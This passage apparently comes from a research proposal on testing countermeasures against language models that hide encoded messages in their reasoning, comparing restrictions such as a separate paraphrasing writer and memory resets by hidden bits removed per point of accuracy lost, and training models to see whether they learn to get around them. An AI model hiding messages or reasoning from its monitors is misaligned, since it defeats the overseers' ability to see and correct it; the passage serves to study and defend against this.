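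The experimenters still need to measure accuracy to see how much each restriction reduces it. A copy of the model that had never learned a code should do the same tasks under the same restriction. If both copies lost accuracy equally, the restriction itself would be the cause, but if only the copy with the code did worse, the code was probably interfering with its work. The experimenters could then compare designs by how many hidden bits each removes per point of accuracy lost.

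In a second round, the models would keep training under each restriction, with a reward for recovering the message. This would show whether they learn to get around the restriction, which is the main concern with a separate writer. During training, the experimenters would have to check that a falling recovery rate didn't just mean the models were losing the original code, since even unrelated fine-tuning can erase one.

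The known messages should also come in two versions, one that stays the same and one that the model must update after every reset or sub-question. If only the fixed message got through, that would confirm that cutting memory mainly limits hidden calculation. A model that invents its own code might still do better than one that learns the experimenters' code, so recovering few bits would be weaker evidence than recovering many.
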